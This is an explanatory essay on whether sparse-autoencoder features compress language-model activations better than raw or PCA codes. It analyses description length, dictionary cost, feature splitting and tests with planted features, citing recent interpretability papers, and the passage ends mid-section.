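# Whether interpretability features give compact, stable descriptions of model behaviour

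## Features, circuits and the length of a description

Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that tries to explain how a neural network arrives at its outputs by breaking the network into parts and finding out what they do. The numbers that define a network already describe it fully, but there are millions or billions of them, and reading them explains little. Most methods in the field rest on the hope that a network's behaviour also has a far shorter description, built from a limited set of parts, and that the same parts still describe the network when the inputs change or it is trained further. A test of this has to count every part of the description, because leaving some out can make it look shorter than it is.

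### The pieces

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. The layers multiply the lists by large tables of numbers called *weights*, mix in information from earlier tokens, and apply simple nonlinear steps such as setting negative values to zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The intermediate results, called *activations*, differ from token to token. The model then outputs a probability for each possible next token.

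A list of 768 activations is a point in a space of 768 dimensions. A *feature* is a direction in that space that some method has learned and that is active on few inputs. For example, a feature might be strongly active on text about baseball and hardly active on anything else. A feature in this sense may or may not correspond to a unit of the model's own computation. Researchers look at directions because single positions in the list, called *neurons*, often respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. The overlap does little harm as long as few features are active at once.

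The standard tool for pulling such features apart is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation vector x as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large *dictionary*:

x ≈ r₁d₁ + r₂d₂ + … + rₙdₙ, with nearly all the r's equal to zero.

An SAE is an autoencoder with a wide middle layer instead of the traditional narrow one. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) notes that this layer has many more neurons than the layers of the language model. Two numbers measure an SAE's performance. *L0* is the average number of features active on one token. The *fraction of variance unexplained* (FVU) is the squared error of the reconstruction divided by the squared error of always predicting the average activation. At an FVU of 0.1 the SAE captures 90% of the variance, and above 1 it does worse than always predicting the average.

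A feature describes what the network represents at one place, whereas a *circuit* describes how pieces work together. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computation, with features or whole components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. Researchers test a proposed circuit by *ablation*, which means removing a part, or replacing its output with something uninformative, and seeing how the model's answer changes. If the circuit is right, ablating everything outside it should leave the behaviour roughly unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that a mechanistic explanation is always relative to a behaviour and to a distribution of examples, so "the circuit for closing brackets" is shorthand for a circuit that closes brackets in a particular collection of prompts.

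### Counting the bits

*Description length* is the number of bits it takes to transmit a description to someone who lacks it, including whatever the receiver needs in order to decode it. Information theory sets the price. An event to which the code assigns probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so common events get short codewords, and the average cost is the *entropy*:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.47 bits per toss, so a sender can encode a thousand tosses in about 469 bits. However, the receiver needs to know the 90% figure to decode them, and sending it as a whole percentage takes 7 bits. That adds little to the total for a thousand tosses. For ten tosses, the total is 4.7 + 7 = 11.7 bits, which is more than the 10 bits needed to record each toss as heads or tails.

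That is a *two-part code*: first a codebook, then the messages written with it. The general form, which *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) traces to Rissanen's minimum description length principle of 1978, is

L(D; M) = L(M) + L(D | M),

where L(M) is the cost of the model that serves as codebook and L(D | M) the cost of the data once the receiver has it. The principle favours the model with the smallest total.

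Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat SAEs as lossy compression schemes for activations. The dictionary is the codebook, and the message for each token lists which features are active and how strongly. Because the reconstruction is inexact, comparing two dictionaries only makes sense at the same level of error, or distortion. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) therefore counts the bits needed to describe an activation at a chosen distortion.

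The sizes in this example are invented but realistic. An activation of 768 numbers at 16 bits each takes 12,288 bits to send uncompressed. A dictionary of 16,384 features, each also 768 numbers at 16 bits, takes about 201 million bits. If 20 features are active on a token, and each takes 14 bits to identify and 8 bits for its strength, the message is 440 bits long. This saves 11,848 bits per token, so it takes about 17,000 tokens to offset the size of the dictionary. Even this comparison favours the SAE, because a fair baseline would be allowed the same error as the SAE's reconstruction. That baseline would need fewer than 12,288 bits per activation, so the break-even point would come later.

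### Four things to describe

The number of bits a description needs depends on what it describes. Suppose a small model adds any two two-digit numbers correctly. Someone might describe its activations. Just before it answers 23 + 34, for example, perhaps only the feature for 57 is active. Or they might describe its output on the task, where the short description "it prints the sum" covers all 8,100 cases. Neither description explains how the model computes the sum.

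The length of a description of the weights a model uses on an input depends on the model's mechanism. Suppose the model adds two-digit numbers. If it carries digits the way schoolchildren do, a few groups of weights may be enough to compute every sum. If it has memorised the sums one by one, few weights matter for 23 + 34, but a full description has 8,100 entries, one for each pair of numbers. A summary fact such as "accuracy 100%" takes almost no bits to state and is equally true of both models, although a proof of it can be very long. So a short description of one of these things (the weights used on one input, the full mechanism or the accuracy) may not provide a short description of another.

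The gap between activations and weights matters most in practice. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, object to methods that fit simple functions to the activations because these functions differ in form from anything in the network. This makes it hard to connect the resulting account with the weights and nonlinearities that do the computing, and to predict what the network will do on inputs unlike the ones studied. They decompose the weights instead, because a network seems not to use all of them at once. A weight contributes nothing if it reads from a direction in which the current activation has no component, or if its effect runs through a neuron that is at zero. This approach still leaves open which kind of description should be short, since a short list of the active weights is not a short account of what they compute together. Bushnaq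 and colleagues devote a section of their discussion to this choice.

### One feature per data point

*Sparsify* (Sharkey, 2024), a research agenda posted on the AI Alignment Forum in April 2024, framed interpretability as a trade-off between the accuracy of a description and its length. SAEs seemed to do well on both. Training them to reconstruct activations serves accuracy, and the penalty on active features shortens the description by leaving fewer features to list for each data point.

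A commenter on the agenda disputed the second half. He pointed out that an SAE's sparsity requires more features and worsens the loss. In the extreme case, an SAE could have so many features that only one is active at a time, which would make every message as short as possible without helping anyone understand anything better. He added that if a worse loss is acceptable, training a smaller model is an easier way to get a shorter description.

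If every token in the example above gets its own feature, L0 falls to 1, but the two-part code becomes longer than it would be with no dictionary. Each feature takes 12,288 bits in the codebook, the same as the raw activation, and the sender still has to say which feature goes with which token. The total also grows in proportion to the data. Sharkey gave a similar answer without the arithmetic. He thinks the description should cover the network together with a data set, so using one feature per data point makes its length scale linearly with the data. The description grows much more slowly if new inputs are new combinations of parts already described. He applied the same reasoning to the smaller model. If it performs equally well, it presumably packs more computation into fewer weights, and a description of what it does across the data is about as long as before.

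The worry applies to anyone who trains SAEs, because the usual objective contains no term for the size of the codebook. Ayonrinde and colleagues report that naively optimising for reconstruction and sparsity favours extremely wide, sparse SAEs, which is a step towards the absurd case. They propose using description length to correct this.

Part of the objection remains. Sharkey agreed in the exchange that an SAE, as a description of the network alone, is longer than the plain description in neurons, and that he had no formal definition for a description of the network and data set together. The commenter still objected that the argument depends on the words "part", "active" and "compress", and that its conclusion depends largely on what may count as a part. That seems right. The arithmetic above is precise only because it concerns activations, where the parts are vectors and the error is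 a distance. There is no agreed way to define parts or error for computations. Another participant suggested expecting a ten-terabyte model to need a manual of around ten terabytes, or perhaps a hundredth of that if the manual can use concepts that people already have.

### The weights as a rival description

The ten-terabyte figure uses the weights as the baseline. They describe the network completely and exactly on every input, and anyone with access to the model has them. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026), which also builds on the two-part formula, observes that a scientist usually infers a model from noisy data, whereas here the system's closed-form description is available from the start. Interpretability still needs a description that suits a human reader, and the complexity of a statement depends partly on who reads it. The description must also be informative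 as well as short, since calling a component "a mathematical function" is true and brief but useless.

Still, it matters what a description's length is compared with. The small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues took apart has 67 million weights, or about 2.1 billion bits at 32 bits each. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) gave reasons to think that trained networks generally contain far less information than their size suggests.

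In Blier and Ollivier's set-up, Alice wants to send Bob the labels of a collection of images that Bob already has. For MNIST, 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits, the labels take log₂ 10 bits each without any model, or 199 kilobits in total. Sending a trained network and then the corrections would take far more, since a million weights at 32 bits each come to 32 megabits. Alice therefore uses *prequential coding*, which sends no weights. She and Bob agree on an architecture, a training procedure and a random seed. She sends the first few labels uncompressed, and both train the same network on them. The network's predictions let her send the next batch in fewer bits, then both retrain, and so on until Bob has all the labels and can train an exact copy of Alice's network. On MNIST the entire message comes to 4.10 kilobits, about 500 bytes, for a network with 99.5% test accuracy. On CIFAR10,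 50,000 small photographs, the message shrinks from 166 to 45.3 kilobits. Random labels give no such saving, and Blier and Ollivier prove that with high probability no code could compress them appreciably.

This is mixed evidence for the interpretability hope. It shows that a network with very many weights can have a very short description, but that description is a recipe for training the network again. It has no parts to inspect. Bob has to do all the training himself, and afterwards he knows no more about how the network distinguishes a 4 from a 9.

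The claim that those few bits describe the *model* also has a gap. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, call it a heuristic because the message encodes only labels, not weights, but they prove a version of it. Their version uses the prequential length minus the number of bits needed to encode the same labels with the final network. When the network fits its training data almost perfectly, the expected difference is an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights, relative to the distribution of weights that the training procedure produces.

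The prequential code works much less well for language models. In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) tried it on models with 100 million weights and 2 billion tokens of training data, and the code was longer than the weights stored at 32 bits each. The code has to reproduce the exact training text, including detail from which the model learned nothing. In their alternative, a "student" model generates candidate training texts from a shared seed, and a "teacher" model picks the ones worth training on. The sender transmits only the picks, which take up bits only to the extent that teacher and student disagree. This describes models of standard proportions (about 20 training tokens per weight) in roughly 1 bit per weight. At equal loss, larger models need fewer bits in total than smaller ones. However, the code reproduces the student exactly, and the student only approximates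 a network trained in the ordinary way.

These codes are not readable, so they are no substitute for a dictionary of features as an explanation. But they do mean that a description must be shorter to count as compact. A feature-based account of an entire network at 4 bits per weight would be much smaller than the weight file but still several times longer than the shortest known codes for comparable networks.

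### Why the codebook has to last

The coin example already contained the reason why stability belongs in the same ledger as brevity: a codebook is worth its cost only if there are enough messages to write with it. Now let there be m conditions, which could be different kinds of text, or successive versions of a model as its developers train it further. Write C for the cost of one codebook, K for the number of codebooks that the m conditions require between them, and M_c for the message bits in condition c. Then

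total bits = K · C + M₁ + M₂ + … + M_m.

K = 1 if one dictionary serves every condition, and K = m if each condition needs its own. With five conditions, separate dictionaries the size of the hypothetical one above would take a billion bits before the sender transmits any messages. If a share s of the features carries over from the first dictionary to each later one, the sender only has to supply the rest, and the total codebook length is about C · (1 + (m − 1)(1 − s)). With s = 0.7 and five conditions, that is the length of 2.2 dictionaries.

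One can always hold K at 1 by keeping the same dictionary. Features that fit badly then make the messages longer, because they leave larger errors to correct or require more features to be active. An SAE whose unexplained variance jumps on unfamiliar text is therefore unstable in the sense that matters here, even though its dictionary has not changed.

If two SAEs trained on the same activations of the same model, but with different random seeds, learn different features, the sender can discard one dictionary. K stays at 1, and the disagreement adds no bits to the description. It does undermine the reading of the features as a fact about the model, since a dictionary with different entries would have served equally well. Labels and findings for one team's dictionary also do not transfer to another's, so each team has to repeat the work of interpretation.

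## How many bits a sparse dictionary saves

*Interpretability as Compression* calculates how many bits it takes to code one token's activations in the eighth layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Coding them through an SAE released by the researcher Joseph Bloom takes 1,405 bits, against 5,376 bits for coding them directly. Most of that difference arises because the SAE code makes errors and the direct code makes almost none. At equal error, the SAE saves about a quarter of the bits by a generous estimate. It may save nothing compared with a code that takes into account the directions in which the activations vary most.

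### The price of a message

In the two-part code for activations, the tolerance can limit the squared error of the reconstruction, or how much worse the model's predictions get when the reconstructions replace the real activations. (The receiver has no use for the half of the SAE that turns activations into features, so that half costs nothing.) In each token's message, naming one of D features takes log₂ D bits, and giving its strength takes another B bits, so

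bits per token ≲ L0 · (B + log₂ D).

Reaching the same error with fewer active features (a lower L0) usually takes a larger dictionary (a higher D). D affects the message length only through its logarithm, so a small drop in L0 can offset a large increase in D. Bloom's SAE has 25,000 features, of which 65 are active on an average token. Doubling the dictionary would add one bit to each feature's name, but with 7-bit strengths the message would still get shorter if L0 fell from 65 to 62. The formula therefore favours very wide dictionaries unless the message length also includes the bits needed to send the dictionary.

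The formula prices each feature separately. This reflects a requirement that Ayonrinde and colleagues call *independent additivity*: the explanation of several features together should be roughly the sum of their separate explanations,

e(z₁ + z₂ + …) ≈ e(z₁) + e(z₂) + …

In their example, "big", "blue", "bouncy" and "ball" add up to a big blue bouncy ball. The argument for the requirement is that a dictionary of 25,000 features has over 312 million pairs, and nobody could remember them all if each pair had its own meaning. A nonlinear decoder might compress the activations further, but the requirement rules it out because the effect of one feature would then depend on which others were active.

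Raw neurons also pass the additivity test, since an activation vector is the sum of each neuron's contribution. The paper counts raw activations as an additive code, although it describes them as too entangled to interpret. Additivity therefore lets a reader consider features one at a time, but does not guarantee that any of them is meaningful. The formula also covers only vectors and strengths. Someone still has to describe the 25,000 features in words, which takes more bits.

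### GPT-2 in bits

With 7 bits per strength, Bloom's SAE costs 65 × (7 + 14.6) = 1,405 bits per token. The raw activations are 768 numbers, which at 7 bits each come to 5,376. (Activations can be negative, so strictly they need an eighth bit for the sign, but nothing below depends on it.)

The paper adds a third code at the sparse extreme, with a separate feature for every activation that could occur. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and the SAE's training texts are 128 tokens long, so this dictionary has 50,257¹²⁸ entries. Identifying an entry takes 128 × log₂ 50,257, or about 1,999 bits. With L0 = 1, the formula gives 7 + 1,999 = 2,006 bits. The paper reports 13,993, which is 7 × 1,999, so the authors seem to have multiplied the two terms instead of adding them.

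With the correction, the SAE still has the shortest message of the three, but the sparse extreme now comes second, well ahead of the raw activations. The sparse extreme's message gets much shorter if the dictionary only has to cover a particular data set, because naming one of a billion stored activations takes 30 bits. Such a dictionary has one feature per data point, and only its size rules it out. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave the dictionary out of their per-token figures because its size stays fixed while the messages accumulate, but this dictionary grows with the data set.

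Sending a 128-token text word for word also takes 1,999 bits, or less than 16 bits per token. A receiver who has GPT-2 can run it on the text and compute all 128 activations exactly. No SAE comes close to encoding the activations in so few bits. But as with the training recipes that Blier and Ollivier counted, the receiver gets the numbers without an explanation of them.

### The same error for both codes

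Ayonrinde and colleagues compare an SAE that captures 93% of the variance with two codes that lose nothing. They acknowledge that this is slightly unfair, which understates the problem. They do not compare the codes at equal error, but a rough comparison is easy to do.

Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon founded, gives the fewest bits that can describe a source at a given error. For a fixed total variance, the hardest source to describe is Gaussian noise that varies equally in every direction. At an FVU of 0.07, 768 such numbers need

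(768 / 2) × log₂(1 / 0.07) ≈ 1,473 bits.

Any other source of 768 numbers with the same total variance needs that many bits or fewer. The bound assumes ideal vector coding, in which the sender encodes long runs of activations jointly. Rounding each number and then compressing the result typically takes about a quarter of a bit more per number, or about 195 more bits in total here. The comparison also ignores the small error from rounding the SAE's strengths to 7 bits.

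The SAE's 1,405 bits are also an upper bound, because they encode the order of the 65 features, which carries no information. Sending the features as an unordered set saves log₂(65!), or about 302 bits, which leaves about 1,102. Basing each feature's code length on how often it is active gives nearly the same total if all features are equally common, and a smaller total if some are much more common than others.

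| Code for one GPT-2 token | Bits | Variance missed |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations, 7 bits per number | 5,376 | almost none |
| SAE, features sent as a list | 1,405 | 7% |
| SAE, features sent as a set | 1,102 | 7% |
| Ideal code for the hardest source | 1,473 | at most 7% |
| SAE as a set, plus a correction for its error | 5,005 | almost none |

At 7% error, the SAE saves 371 bits, or 25%. The last row compares the totals when the sender also transmits what the SAE missed. That remainder has 7% of the original variance, so each of its 768 numbers needs about 1.9 bits fewer than a raw activation. The saving is still 371 bits, but this is only 7% of the larger total. With the paper's own figure of 1,405 bits, the savings fall to 5% and 1%.

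### A baseline that knows the variance

The hardest possible source is a lenient opponent, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. *Principal component analysis* (PCA) finds these directions and ranks them by variance. A code can then spend its bits where the variance is. If component j has variance λⱼ and the sender accepts an error of θ on each component, the cost for a Gaussian source is

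Σ ½ log₂(λⱼ / θ),

summed over the components whose variance exceeds θ. The others get no bits at all. Engineers call this rule *reverse water-filling*. *Query Independent Variable Rate Visual Token Coding* (2026) applies it to visual tokens, the vectors that represent pieces of an image. With a budget of 256 bits per token, only 153 of the 512 components receive any bits, while at 1,024 bits all of them do. The paper does not compare this code with an SAE.

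Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the first component holds 97% of the variance in GPT-2's middle layer. The cause is *massive activations*, which are very large values in a few dimensions at a few token positions. If Bloom's 93% refers to activations like these, a code could match it by sending one rough number per token. That number would take about 2.3 bits. Keeping only the first component loses 3% of the variance, so the error in that component can be as much as 4% of the total, and ½ log₂(97/4) ≈ 2.3. Explained variance would then be a poor measure of how much information a code conveys.

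Delisle and Tan therefore also measure the error outside the first component, allowing each method 64 numbers per token. For GPT-2, their SAE has 3,072 features and misses 14% of the remaining variance. Ordinary PCA, which uses the same 64 components for every token, misses 54%, and an adaptive version that lets each token use its own 64 components misses 36%. The SAE also beats both kinds of PCA in the eight other models for which they report the comparison. Its improvement relative to adaptive PCA's error is smallest in Qwen-2.5-7B, where the SAE misses 32% and adaptive PCA misses 47%.

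Codes with the same number of coefficients can take different numbers of bits, because an SAE code must also specify which features are active. As before, the bit counts for GPT-2 encode the active items as a set, with 7 bits for each SAE strength and 8 for each signed PCA coefficient. Ordinary PCA takes about 510 bits, adaptive PCA about 830 and the SAE about 890. The SAE uses 8% more bits than adaptive PCA but reduces the unexplained share from 36% to 14%. This comparison is better evidence for sparse dictionaries than the original GPT-2 example, because both codes are lossy and both must specify which items they use.

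However, cutting off after 64 components is a wasteful way to use PCA. The water-filling rule would give many more components a few bits each. Delisle and Tan's figures allow a rough estimate of the bits this would take. If the 64 components include the dominant one, the other 63 hold 46% of the remaining variance and the last 704 hold 54%. In the worst case, where variance is spread evenly within each group, an ideal code needs about 895 bits, plus about 9 for the dominant component, to reach the SAE's 14% error, which is practically the same as the SAE's 890.

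The estimate could be off in either direction. Two bits more or less per strength would change the SAE's figure by 128 bits. Simple rounding would make the PCA code longer, while knowing each component's variance could only make it shorter. The figures are too rough to show which code is shorter, but they do not support the idea that sparse features compress GPT-2's activations far better than older methods. For about the same number of bits, the SAE gives a message of 64 named items instead of small amounts of information about hundreds of components.

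Squared error may also be the wrong thing to hold equal when comparing bits. In *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, Deshpande (2026) shows that SAEs with the same sparsity and error can preserve different information. Deshpande trained SAEs on block 8 of GPT-2 with an extra penalty for distorting what a linear predictor can recover from the reconstruction. Across three paired runs, these SAEs matched ordinary ones in reconstruction error but reduced this distortion by 10.6% to 11.4%.

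Other recent papers discuss rate and distortion but don't count bits. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) takes the sum of the feature strengths as the rate. Halving every strength while doubling the length of every feature direction would halve that sum without shortening the message. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, use L0 as the rate and treat the dictionary as shared, so they don't count its size. These measures can be useful for theory, but they don't show whether an SAE gives a shorter description than PCA.

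### Paying for the dictionary

Bloom's dictionary consists of 25,000 × 768 numbers, or 153.6 million bits at 8 bits each. Compared with raw activations, the SAE saves 3,971 bits per token, so the total savings equal the dictionary's size after about 39,000 tokens. Compared with the 1,473-bit bound, reaching that point takes about 414,000 tokens if the features are sent as a set and over 2 million if they are sent as a list.

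None of these break-even points requires much text. Delisle and Tan train their SAEs on 5 million tokens, a modest number for the field. The size of the dictionary is therefore a minor obstacle as long as the dictionary saves some bits per token to offset it. If a PCA code is equally short, the dictionary saves nothing, and the PCA table of 768 × 768 numbers takes only 4.7 million bits. The break-even points also assume that the dictionary keeps fitting the text.

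### Strokes, dots and whole digits

Ayonrinde and colleagues also tried using description length to choose between SAEs. They trained SAEs directly on the MNIST digits, with no other network involved. They fixed the tolerated mean squared error at 0.0150 and trained SAEs with many combinations of width and L0 that reached it. They then rounded the feature strengths as coarsely as they could without noticeably changing the error, which left about 5 bits per active feature. Finally, they added up the entropies of all the features in each SAE and chose the SAE with the smallest total.

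Narrow SAEs with many active features produced long messages because each message had to include many feature strengths. Their features looked like dots or small fragments that could belong to almost any digit. Very wide SAEs had few active features, but naming each one took many bits, and the features looked like whole digits copied from the data. SAEs between these extremes gave the shortest code, and their features looked like pen strokes. A stroke is a sensible unit for compression because it covers many pixels and still occurs in several digits.

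This result is attractive because the procedure uses no information about strokes. Digits are also a favourable case, because people make them out of pen strokes, so an observer knows in advance what a good decomposition should look like. That is not true of a language model's activations. The authors judged the features by eye and did not have people rate them.

Their total also leaves out the bits needed to describe the dictionary, which matter more here than for GPT-2 because MNIST is a small dataset. A feature covering 784 pixels takes 6,272 bits at 8 bits per pixel. Spread over 60,000 images, a thousand such features would add about 105 bits per image. Including these bits would favour dictionaries with fewer features, and might move the optimum from strokes towards smaller fragments.

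*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) claims that using description length instead of sparsity avoids unwanted feature splitting, gives a principled way to choose an SAE's width, and makes the explanation unique. The MNIST experiment supports the second claim for one small data set. It does not test the third, because finding the best width does not show that two SAEs of that width would learn the same features. The paper also leaves open how to ensure that the chosen features affect what the model does. The first claim holds only under a condition, as a small example shows.

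### When two features become three

*Feature splitting* occurs when a larger dictionary contains several narrower versions of one feature from a smaller dictionary. Some splits draw a useful distinction, but others waste space. For example, Ayonrinde and colleagues mention a dictionary with dozens of features for the letter P in different contexts.

Their toy model has two features, A and B, that are either on or off. A dictionary can hold just these two and activate both when both are present. Or it can hold three that never overlap: "A without B", "B without A" and "A and B together". The reconstructions are identical. Suppose A and B are each present on 10% of tokens. Pricing each on/off feature at its entropy gives these totals per token:

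| | Two features | Three features |
|---|---|---|
| A and B independent: bits | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| A and B independent: L0 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Both present on 8% of tokens: bits | 0.938 | 0.685 |
| Both present on 8% of tokens: L0 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

The split lowers L0 in both cases, as it does whenever A and B ever occur together, because the three-feature dictionary never has two features active at once. It lowers description length only in the second case. This reduction begins when A and B coincide on about 2.5% of tokens, compared with the 1% expected by chance. A third feature also adds 6,144 bits to the dictionary for a GPT-2-sized vector at 8 bits per number. In the second case, the shorter messages make up for this after about 24,000 tokens.

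Both dictionaries describe the same four states: neither feature, only A, only B, or both. A code for the states themselves takes 0.938 bits in the first case and 0.680 in the second, whichever dictionary the sender has. The dictionaries need different numbers of bits only because the sender codes each feature separately, as independent additivity requires. The criterion's preference between them therefore depends on an assumption about how people read features as well as on the data.

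A short code also doesn't guarantee that each feature represents one concept. The vector for "A and B together" can be described equally well as a finer feature produced by feature splitting or as a muddle of two concepts. Mencattini and colleagues take the second view. They study what is lost by forbidding such mixtures when the data is made from known concepts with orthogonal directions.

The same numbers illustrate their result if at most one feature may be active on a token. A dictionary with only A and B has to drop one of them on the 8% of tokens that contain both. It averages 0.12 active features per token (its L0) and has an error of 0.08, measured in units of one concept's squared length. Adding the mixed feature brings the error to zero without raising L0. Under some simplifying assumptions, Mencattini and colleagues prove that, for any dictionary with one concept per feature, L0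 plus the error equals the average number of concepts present, which is 0.2 in this example. Such a dictionary therefore needs an L0 of 0.2 to reach zero error, compared with 0.12 when the mixed feature is included. They call this increase a rate tax, and it grows with the number of concepts that tend to occur together.

SAEs trained in a synthetic experiment with 20 concepts in six dimensions showed the same trade-off. The trade-off is harder to measure in real models because nobody has a list of the true concepts. Mencattini and colleagues worked out how a valid measure of concept mixing must behave, then checked existing measures against these requirements on SAEs for GPT-2 and Google's Gemma models. No widely used measure clearly passed. A compute-heavy method that has a language model write and score explanations of features did worse than far simpler ones.

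### Trees and blocks

A code can be shorter if some features occur only in the presence of others. Every bird is an animal, so a sender can first say whether "animal" is active and, only if it is, whether "bird" is too. Ayonrinde and colleagues show that this tree-shaped code is always shorter than one with separate features for "bird" and "animal other than a bird", but the saving can be tiny. If animals come up on 10% of tokens and birds on 2%, the separate features take 0.544 bits per token and the tree takes 0.541.

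The tree does better against a dictionary in which "animal" stays on for birds but the sender codes the two features as if they were unrelated. That code takes 0.610 bits, so the tree saves 11%. The tree's L0 is 0.12, against 0.10 for the separate features, so training for sparsity would discourage the tree. The main argument for trees is therefore that they keep a general concept like "animal" as a single feature with almost no extra bits.

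*Structuring Sparsity* tests a related idea on DINOv3, a vision model. Its dictionaries consist of blocks, each containing a few directions that switch on together. A block can represent something that varies continuously, such as the orientation of a curve, whereas an ordinary SAE needs a separate feature for each range of angles. Blocks also take fewer bits to identify. Specifying which 16 blocks of three directions are active, out of 8,192 blocks, takes about 164 bits, while specifying 48 individual features from the same 24,576 directions takes about 497.

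To compare dictionaries at equal error, the paper counts the bits needed to encode the leftover error down to a chosen level of distortion, plus a share of the bits needed to encode the dictionary. To choose the level, the researchers degraded DINOv3's activations and measured when performance on downstream tasks fell. Image classification and segmentation were almost unaffected with 20% of the variance missing, but depth estimation got worse once more than about 10% was missing. At the 20% level, one type of block dictionary gave shorter descriptions than ordinary SAEs at every width and sparsity they tried, and blocks of two to four directions worked best. Another type did best with one to three directions per block (with one direction per block, it is an ordinary SAE).

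The researchers trust the direction of the effect more than any exact block size, because the minima are shallow. The comparison covers block dictionaries and SAEs. Without a dictionary, the whole activation would count as leftover error, and the same formula would give the length of a PCA code.

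## What the dictionary leaves out, and how it compares with random ones

If an SAE misses 7% of the variance, the missing part may be noise or something that later layers depend on. Researchers check by running the model with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the original activation and measuring the *loss*. The loss is the average of −log₂ p over a text, where p is the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. It is also a code length, the number of bits per token needed to send the text to someone who has the model.

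Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model's loss is normally 4.0 bits per token, 4.3 when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and 14 when zeros replace it. Papers usually report the share of the loss recovered, which here is (14 − 4.3) / (14 − 4.0) = 97%. A high score is easy to get, because putting zeros in the middle of a model ruins its predictions. The 0.3 extra bits are more informative, since one can ask how much smaller an ordinary model would have to be to do that much worse. The commenter on Sharkey's agenda had this comparison in mind when he suggested training a smaller model instead.

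### The error that stays

Wider dictionaries reconstruct activations better, but the gains shrink. In 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI fitted the squared error with a power law plus a constant,

error ≈ a · D^(−b) + c,

where D is the number of features. If the trend continues, no amount of widening removes c. Later measurements also suggest that width matters little over the usual range. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, varied the dictionary from 16 to 128 times the length of the activation vector in a small language model, and the standard metrics stayed about the same. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies SAEs to vectors that summarise satellite data. Going from 512 to 2,048 features at an L0 of 16 changed the explained variance by less than one percentage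 point. Raising L0 helped much more, but that makes every message longer.

Researchers call the remaining error *dark matter*. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) splits it into features absent from the dictionary, error that a linear function of the activation can predict, and nonlinear error. A larger dictionary is an obvious remedy only for the first. Optimising the feature strengths separately for each input raised the explained variance but only slightly reduced the nonlinear error, so a poor choice of strengths can't be its only cause. Using sparse autoencoders trained on earlier components of the model also reduced the nonlinear error.

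*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, warns that papers use "dark matter" for several different quantities, so their percentages are not comparable. Some of what the dictionary leaves out may have a structure that sparse features describe poorly. Some is left out because the dictionary was fitted badly. For example, it may contain *dead features*, which take up space but never activate. The survey treats the origin of the constant c as an open question.

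An SAE's total error can also be small while its error outside the dominant component is large. In Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B, the share of variance missed is roughly 890 times larger outside that component than overall. Their remedy, called bypass, removes 33.9% of the error outside the dominant component in Qwen-2.5-7B but only 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models they tested.

### Planted features

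Even a small error doesn't show that the features are the right ones. To test whether SAEs find the right features, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation by adding about 20 of them with varying strengths. They then trained SAEs with the same number of features and an L0 of 20.

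The researchers used four kinds of SAE. *TopK* keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for every activation, while *BatchTopK* keeps a fixed number on average across a batch. *JumpReLU* learns a threshold for each feature, and *Matryoshka* SAEs learn nested dictionaries of increasing size. The researchers measured recovery as the cosine similarity between each planted feature and the closest learned one (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular).

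In the simplest setting, where all planted features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka each explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. With BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a match above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of them. In the harder setting, the rarest features appeared about once in 300,000 activations and the most common about once in 16. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones.

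In the harder setting, description length is a poor guide to how many of the planted features a dictionary contains. Four dictionaries of the same size, with about the same L0 and error, give codes of about the same length, but one contains several times as many planted features as the others.

The test is harsh in one respect, which is how much its features interfere with each other. With 20 random directions active in 100 dimensions, reading a feature's strength off its own direction picks up interference of about 0.45 times a typical strength. With 160 random directions active in 2,304 dimensions, the numbers for the Gemma SAEs below, the interference would be about 0.26 times. Still, TopK's near-perfect result shows that the simplest version of the test is solvable. The planted features are also independent of each other, unlike real ones. On SynthSAEBench, a benchmark with correlated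 features, TopK again did best, with an average best match of 0.64 or 0.83 depending on L0, against 0.31 to 0.50 for the others.

### Partly random dictionaries

On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs in which they held one part at or near random values. An SAE has an *encoder*, which determines when each feature is active and how strongly, and a *decoder*, which holds the feature directions. A frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training, and a frozen encoder stays random except for its activation thresholds. In a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can change, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or higher.

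They tested the dictionaries in three ways besides reconstruction. In the interpretability test, GPT-4o-mini describes a feature from passages that activate it, then uses the description to predict which of 100 new passages also activate it. Half of them do, so guessing scores 0.5. *Sparse probing* tries to predict something about a text, such as its sentiment, from one or a few features. The editing test swaps feature strengths so that, for example, the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the city's language. Its score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

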